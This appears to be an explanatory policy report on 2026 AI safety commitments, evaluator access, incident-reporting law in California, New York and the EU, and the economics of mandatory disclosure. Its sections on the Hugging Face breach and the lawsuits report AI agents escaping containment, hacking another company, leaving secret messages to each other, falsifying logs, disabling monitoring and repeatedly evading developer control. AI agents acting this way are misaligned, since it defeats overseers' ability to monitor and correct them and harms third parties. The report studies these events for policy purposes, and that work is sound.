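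Meta, one of the signatories, wrote most of the text. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed in 2023, and staying out of the accord did not end their other arrangements, such as Microsoft's testing agreement with CAISI.

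President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord has no penalties, and Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what it calls for. The text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of trusting companies so much to police themselves after the recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan saw the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

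### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
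|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

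The December deadlines are specific enough that anyone could tell if a company missed one, for example if Meta has not announced a roadmap by New Year's Day. The January deadlines are less strict, because a company could meet the first with undemanding standards, and a company that only aims to hold a meeting has not broken its promise if the meeting never happens. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and wait years for a result.

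The companies hire these auditors themselves. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law requires those auditors to be independent of their clients. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees the question of who audits the AI auditors as a giant loophole in the accord. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them. Even so, the accord leaves an obvious risk that a company will pick an auditor it expects to be lenient.

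Another voluntary pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, came that same week. Its signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and its ten principles for responsible AI grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). It is too early to check whether the companies are following them.

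### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made a more demanding promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic began within about a month. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Anthropic's evaluators now also include the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, whose commenter had complained in 2024 that such work depended on the companies' goodwill. Accenture and SecureBio have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

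OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these as pilots, each with a defined subject. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

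Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms for work at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic, which Сизов (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

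| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| **Access** | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
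| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Comment on redactions** | METR may say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

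METR's terms at Anthropic are better than those for its earlier work there, when the company could veto a review. Anthropic can still redact certain categories of information, which could obscure an important finding that is hard to explain without describing the model's architecture. But METR can tell readers that something was redacted and that it disagrees with the redaction, so Anthropic would find it hard to remove an embarrassing passage unnoticed.

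Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records available to Apollo don't cover that week, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the information that an outsider is least likely to find in documents.

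Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

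Von Arx has the better argument that this is not "employee-like" access, since few employees would need permission to talk to a colleague. It is less certain that OpenAI has broken its promise, because the company calls the pilots a first phase. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge but plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which calls for an independent evaluator but does not mention employee-like access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge.

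Even full access would leave doubts about METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before METR's team started, and the later terms address some of the concern about publication, but not the objection that METR has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but the law gives those examiners their access, and a bank can't withdraw it.

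## What must developers report under the laws now in force?

California and the European Union have turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

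### Which companies California's law covers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Including affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding these duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

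Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a huge model with investors' money and has few customers yet is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which concerns danger. The start-up must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 sets a penalty only for large developers, so the state would need another law to punish the start-up for ignoring these duties.

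The legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier". The revenue test is a poor way to identify them, because a company with little revenue can still build one of the most capable models. The legislature partly anticipated this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

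### What the public sees

A large developer's main public document is its safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one of its thresholds, and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

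The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It can therefore weaken its own rules as long as it explains why, and the public may learn of the change up to a month later.

The transparency report is due at or before the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It can publish this information in a system card, the technical document that developers usually release with a new model.

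For a model above the compute threshold, a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break California law. Calling the release experimental would not excuse the delay, because the law applies whenever a developer makes a model available to a third party for use.

A developer need not publish a report when it gives a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so a company can send an unreleased model to CAISI without publishing one. Internal use does not require a report either, so a company's own staff could work with its most capable model for months before the public learns anything about it.

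### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default schedule is every three months, according to the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but a company may set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the main source of information about unreleased models under the law.

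All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The law recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

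Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than Cal OES. The office's form must include at least the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

| What the developer must provide | Who must provide it | When | Who can read it |
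|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | At all times, with a yearly review | Everyone |
| Basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | At or before release | Everyone |
| Summaries of risk assessments and results | Large developers | At or before release | Everyone, apart from redacted passages |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Cal OES staff who need to know |
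| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | State officials, who may pass it on |
| Notice of an imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | An appropriate authority |

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from California's public-records law. The attorney general and Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries.

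In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find such restrictions confusing. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security, and that the federal government is better placed than a state to act on that information.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

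### How much the developer decides

SB 53 lets each large developer decide which tests to run, what score a model must reach and at what danger level to hold a model back. The developer must then follow its own framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

A precise promise in a company's framework is more useful to the public than a vague one, but it carries more legal risk for the company. Suppose one company promises that two outside laboratories will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, while a competitor promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release models that no outsider has tested, the first company has broken the law and the competitor probably hasn't.

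The state also has few ways to check what companies report. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly third-party audits.

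SB 53 protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report, and share these reports with directors and officers each quarter.

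The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These are the people most likely to know that a published summary is misleading. An engineer on another team who notices the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. As amended, it has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Both laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, so any gap in the definition applies in all three states.

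New York's law differs from California's mainly in its reporting deadline and its oversight. A developer will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law cannot be enforced before 1 January 2027.

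CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in these laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, that developers should publish safety frameworks. The similarity makes compliance easier because a company can write one framework for several states. It also means several states may repeat California's choices before anyone knows how well those choices work.

### The European duties

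The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The law applies to companies anywhere in the world that put such models on the EU market, including the main American developers.

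Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. Unlike SB 53, the Act requires testing directly, so a company can't avoid testing by writing a vague framework.

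Article 55 doesn't specify which tests developers must run, but the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 provides much of the detail. A company that signs the code agrees to give the AI Office a safety and security report on each model by the time the model enters the EU market. The report describes the tests and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

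Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

Developers must meet the duties in Article 55 whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it meets the same legal requirements.

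The AI Office can also check what a developer reports. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, through a software connection or access to source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. European officials can therefore legally require the kind of access that CAISI gets only by agreement, but they have to request it case by case, and most of the evidence still comes from the developer.

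| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforceable in December 2026** | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| **Compute threshold** | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| **Duty to test** | As the company's own framework provides | As the company's own framework provides | Yes, set by law |
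| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Official access to the model** | No | No | Yes, on request |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but the leading developers have since replaced most of them. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, 300 times the maximum penalty in California. The AI Office has had the power to impose this fine for only four months, so it is too early to tell how the office will use it.

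Information filed in Europe may also reach American officials. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which allows information to be shared with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. The US government might then learn from the EU about an American model whose developer had no duty to report to US authorities.

### Filings and alleged breaches in California

There is little public evidence about SB 53's first year. Developers' frameworks and system cards are online, but their filings to Cal OES are confidential, and the agency's first annual report is not yet due. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

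The specific accusations have come from outsiders who compared companies' published documents. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high" level for hacking risk in OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities. The watchdog said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

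*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader complaint that the Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework that committed it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

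OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its existing practices match legal requirements.

That reply is more convincing for some of the four dangers than for others. The older framework covers hacking, and OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level, in that category, so a reader of that assessment would have known the model was dangerous even without a tier number. The EU's code lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it, so a missing tier for manipulation may not breach SB 53.

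The lack of a loss-of-control assessment in OpenAI's system cards is harder to explain. California's definition includes loss of control, and OpenAI's new framework promises to assess it, but according to the Midas Project the older framework does not. OpenAI may have broken the duty to publish a summary if it made the assessment but left it out of the system cards, or the duty to follow its own framework if it never made the assessment.

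A court would still have to decide whether assessments under one document can satisfy promises in another. If all three alleged breaches brought the maximum penalty, OpenAI would owe $3 million. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and there is no public record of California collecting one.

These complaints show that publication makes some enforcement possible. Anyone can compare a company's framework with its system card and notice a missing section, as the Midas Project did without special access or legal powers. But this works only when public documents reveal the broken promise. If a company published false test results, they might go unnoticed unless an employee came forward.

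### Did the Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Yet it looked like the kind of event that a reporting law should cover.

Arnold and Llerena had reached a more tentative conclusion in July. Nobody was killed or injured and the financial damage was limited, which ruled out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. That left deception of the developer, for which an incident must meet several legal conditions at once.

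They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but public reports at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The agents might simply have used every means available to finish a task. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

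The hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered a breach with limited damage far less severe than the mass injury or property damage in the law's definition.

The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow's statement. In late August, METR and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs clearly deceives a developer that uses them for monitoring.

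The question of catastrophic risk is also not fully settled. The law requires evidence of increased risk, which an incident can provide without causing much damage. When agents escape containment and attack a stranger's computers, the incident is some evidence of the danger of unsupervised cyberattacks, which the law lists among the routes to catastrophe. But the legislature did not define "materially increased" or specify a baseline for comparison. Snow's answer was reasonable in August, though a court that had read the later investigation might disagree.

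A mandatory report would have added little to what the public soon knew. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, well within the 15 days California allows for a report. OpenAI's public account was more detailed than the brief statement the law requires. The deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, KQED reported. A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore get a later deadline.

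The outside investigation was much more informative than any state filing would have been, but OpenAI limited its scope. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A regulator would want to know both, but SB 53 does not require a company to include either in an incident report.

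The same gap applies to events that came to light later. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents.

A later disclosure seems closer to California's definition. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The deception category covers subverting a developer's monitoring, but it also requires deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. The public cannot read any report OpenAI may have filed about the incident.

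The EU's code would cover more of these events, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches does not depend on death or injury. It is less clear whether the code covers unreleased models, since the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before they reach the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The breach occurred a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

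### Proposals to widen the definition

Arnold and Llerena would have developers report incidents that give officials new information about risk. These would include unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even if nobody was hurt. Their main objection to the present rule is that officials need information to judge whether a model deceived its developer or increased catastrophic risk, but the developer does not have to report until it has judged both questions itself.

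They accept that a wider definition would mean more paperwork. Most incidents could therefore have relaxed deadlines, or need only a short notice at first and a fuller report once the company had dealt with the problem. They also want regulators to have the power to refine the definition and investigate. SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to do so. It expressly allows the office to adopt regulations only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's.

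A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is a fair reason to exclude ordinary break-ins, such as the theft of customer records, but it is much less persuasive for an attack that the company's own models carried out.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that the company had previously opposed the law. The company at the centre of the incident and its critics both want a stronger law, so few people are left to argue that the present definition works well.

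### The lawsuits

With no report due under SB 53, officials used other powers. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were jointly seeking answers from the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, issued subpoenas and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents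 more than 80 times during testing.

Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company could have 80 episodes that injured no one and owe the state no incident report. Bonta's office learned of the OpenAI episodes during an investigation, and it alleges that even then OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

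The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but does not mention SB 53. The available remedies may help explain this choice. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, while Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more to the company than either sum.

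OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its contact with the attorney general's office. OpenAI did make these disclosures, which SB 53 had not required, but they don't show whether it withheld other incidents from investigators, as alleged. The court will have to resolve that allegation on evidence that is not yet public.

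Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in September, a case covered in Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The suit relies on California's computer-crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also invokes a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

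Both cases concern harm and the company's conduct rather than a failure to file a report. If the plaintiffs win, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their models, but officials will still depend on companies, whistleblowers or victims to tell them about the next incident.

### The federal attempt to displace state laws

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States that kept such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

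In an inquiry that September, the FCC had already raised the possibility that federal law would preempt, or displace, state law. A week after Trump signed the order, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general sent the commission a letter opposing the idea (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

The order left SB 53 and all its duties in force, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that existing federal law already displaces the state's. The White House asked Congress for a national framework in March 2026, but by September the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, Mission Local reported. In November, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53, including how much detail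 to expect in frameworks and how to sort incident reports.

Under SB 53, Cal OES can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if it is at least about as strict. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and violating it would count as a violation of California law. Cal OES can accept a guidance document as well as a binding federal law, so federal officials could write a voluntary reporting standard that California would enforce against any developer that chose to follow it. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

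## Does a duty to report results discourage testing?

A company that never tests its model for a dangerous ability has no bad result to report. A law that makes developers disclose their results could therefore lead them to run fewer tests, and officials might know less than before. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary products such as drugs and cars. Their work suggests that the risk is real when testing is optional and revealing a bad result would hurt the company. Most of the risk goes away if the law also requires the test, although companies may still choose an easy test.

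There is no public count of the tests AI developers ran before and after California's SB 53 took effect. The argument therefore rests on theory and on evidence from other industries.

### Why silence can look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, explained why companies might reveal bad news even if no law requires it. Customers know that a company with good results would disclose them, so they assume the worst about one that stays silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of this research, calls the outcome the "unraveling result".

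Suppose five developers have safety scores from 1 to 5, and each can prove its score for free. Customers can't see the scores, so at first they assume that a silent developer is average, a 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 do better by publishing. That leaves scores of 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes as well. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes. Only the developer with a 1 is still silent, and customers can work out its score.

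The survey lists eight assumptions behind this result, and several fit frontier AI badly. One is that customers will pay something for any improvement in quality. A company that uses a model to write software has little reason to pay more for one that can't help a stranger make a nerve agent. The harm would fall on other people, so the developer may lose few sales by staying silent about that danger.

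The argument also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. A model may have strong safeguards against biological misuse but tend to break out of its test environment, and its developer can publish only the favorable result.

Competition can keep companies quiet too. The survey describes a model in which two rivals stay silent even though disclosure is free, because an open comparison would push them to compete harder on price. Disclosure can also frighten customers away from a whole industry. The survey uses this to explain why cigarette makers were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

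The most important assumption for testing is that every company already knows how good its product is. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) dropped this assumption in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, a company learns how harmful its product is only if it pays to find out. Customers can't tell whether a silent company got a bad result or never tested, so a company can hide a bad result by staying silent.

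Suppose, for illustration, that products' expected harm is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that half of the companies have tested. Under Polinsky and Shavell's condition for a stable outcome, customers would expect a harm of about 59 from a silent company's product, because untested products average 50 and those with hidden results average about 79. The unraveling stops at that point, since any company whose test shows more than 59 does better by saying nothing. About four in ten of the companies that tested would hide their results.

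### Why a duty can make companies look less

A duty to disclose prevents a company from hiding what it knows, but it also changes what customers infer from silence. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed that a seller will avoid both testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory, which they called paradoxical.

Testing is free in the model. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller that claims not to have tested cannot prove it, and customers suspect that it is hiding a bad result. The seller may as well test and publish. Under a duty to report results, customers can assume that a law-abiding seller that reports nothing did not test. They therefore treat its product as average, and a seller that prefers this to the uncertain result of a test can choose not to test.

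Polinsky and Shavell reached a similar conclusion for tests that cost money. If π(h) is the profit a company makes when customers expect harm h, then under a duty to report results, the test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the company. This is the average profit across all possible results, minus the profit from selling an untested product, which customers expect to cause average harm.

Under voluntary disclosure, the company publishes only if the result shows less harm than m, the harm that customers expect from a silent company. The test is then worth the average of π(h) − π(m) over all possible results, counting any result worse than m as zero. This is always more than the test is worth under a duty, because the company can withhold a bad result and because it earns less if it doesn't test, since customers suspect silent companies.

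Even without these effects, a company may gain too little from testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, when demand follows a straight line, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth half as much to the company as to society. Letting companies hide bad results makes testing worth more to them, which can partly correct this, but it leaves some customers buying products they would avoid if they knew the truth. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule could be better for society, and found no simple condition that determines which.

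Their case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for frontier AI than for most products. In their model, the extra tests benefit society because companies publish more good news, and customers then buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. But for an AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon, bad results matter most, and companies keep those hidden when disclosure is voluntary. On the other hand, their model leaves out a large benefit of private testing. A developer that finds a danger may fix it before release, even if it tells nobody.

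Laboratory experiments suggest that people avoid unwelcome knowledge. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarizes studies based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another. When participants could stay uncertain about how their choice affected the other person, they used the uncertainty as an excuse to be selfish. A company with a safety team and lawyers differs from a student in an experiment, but someone at the company still has to decide whether to order a test whose result could delay a launch.

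### A worked example

This example uses invented amounts, which could be in millions of dollars. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. If it ships a dangerous model, it expects to lose 15 through lawsuits, repairs and lost business. Fixing the danger before release costs 10. A private test costs 0.5 and is always accurate. If the developer has to report that it found a danger, the resulting scrutiny costs another 4, even if it fixes the problem.

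| Rule | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | Tests |
| Duty to report results | 0.5 + 0.2 × (10 + 4) = 3.3 | 3 | Doesn't test |
| Duty to report, and a penalty of 1 for not testing | 3.3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Tests |

Without the duty, the developer finds and fixes any danger, but officials never hear about it. The duty alone makes things worse, because the developer doesn't test. A dangerous model then goes on sale one time in five, and officials still hear nothing. When the penalty is added to the duty, the developer finds any danger, fixes it and reports it.

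The government might instead offer to run the test for free. Officials would see the result, so the developer would still face scrutiny if they found a danger. Its expected cost would be 0.2 × (10 + 4) = 2.8, compared with 2.5 for a private test with no reporting duty. The developer would accept the offer only if sharing the result were worth more than 0.3 to it, perhaps because it would gain officials' goodwill or benefit from their skill at attacks that its own staff can't attempt.

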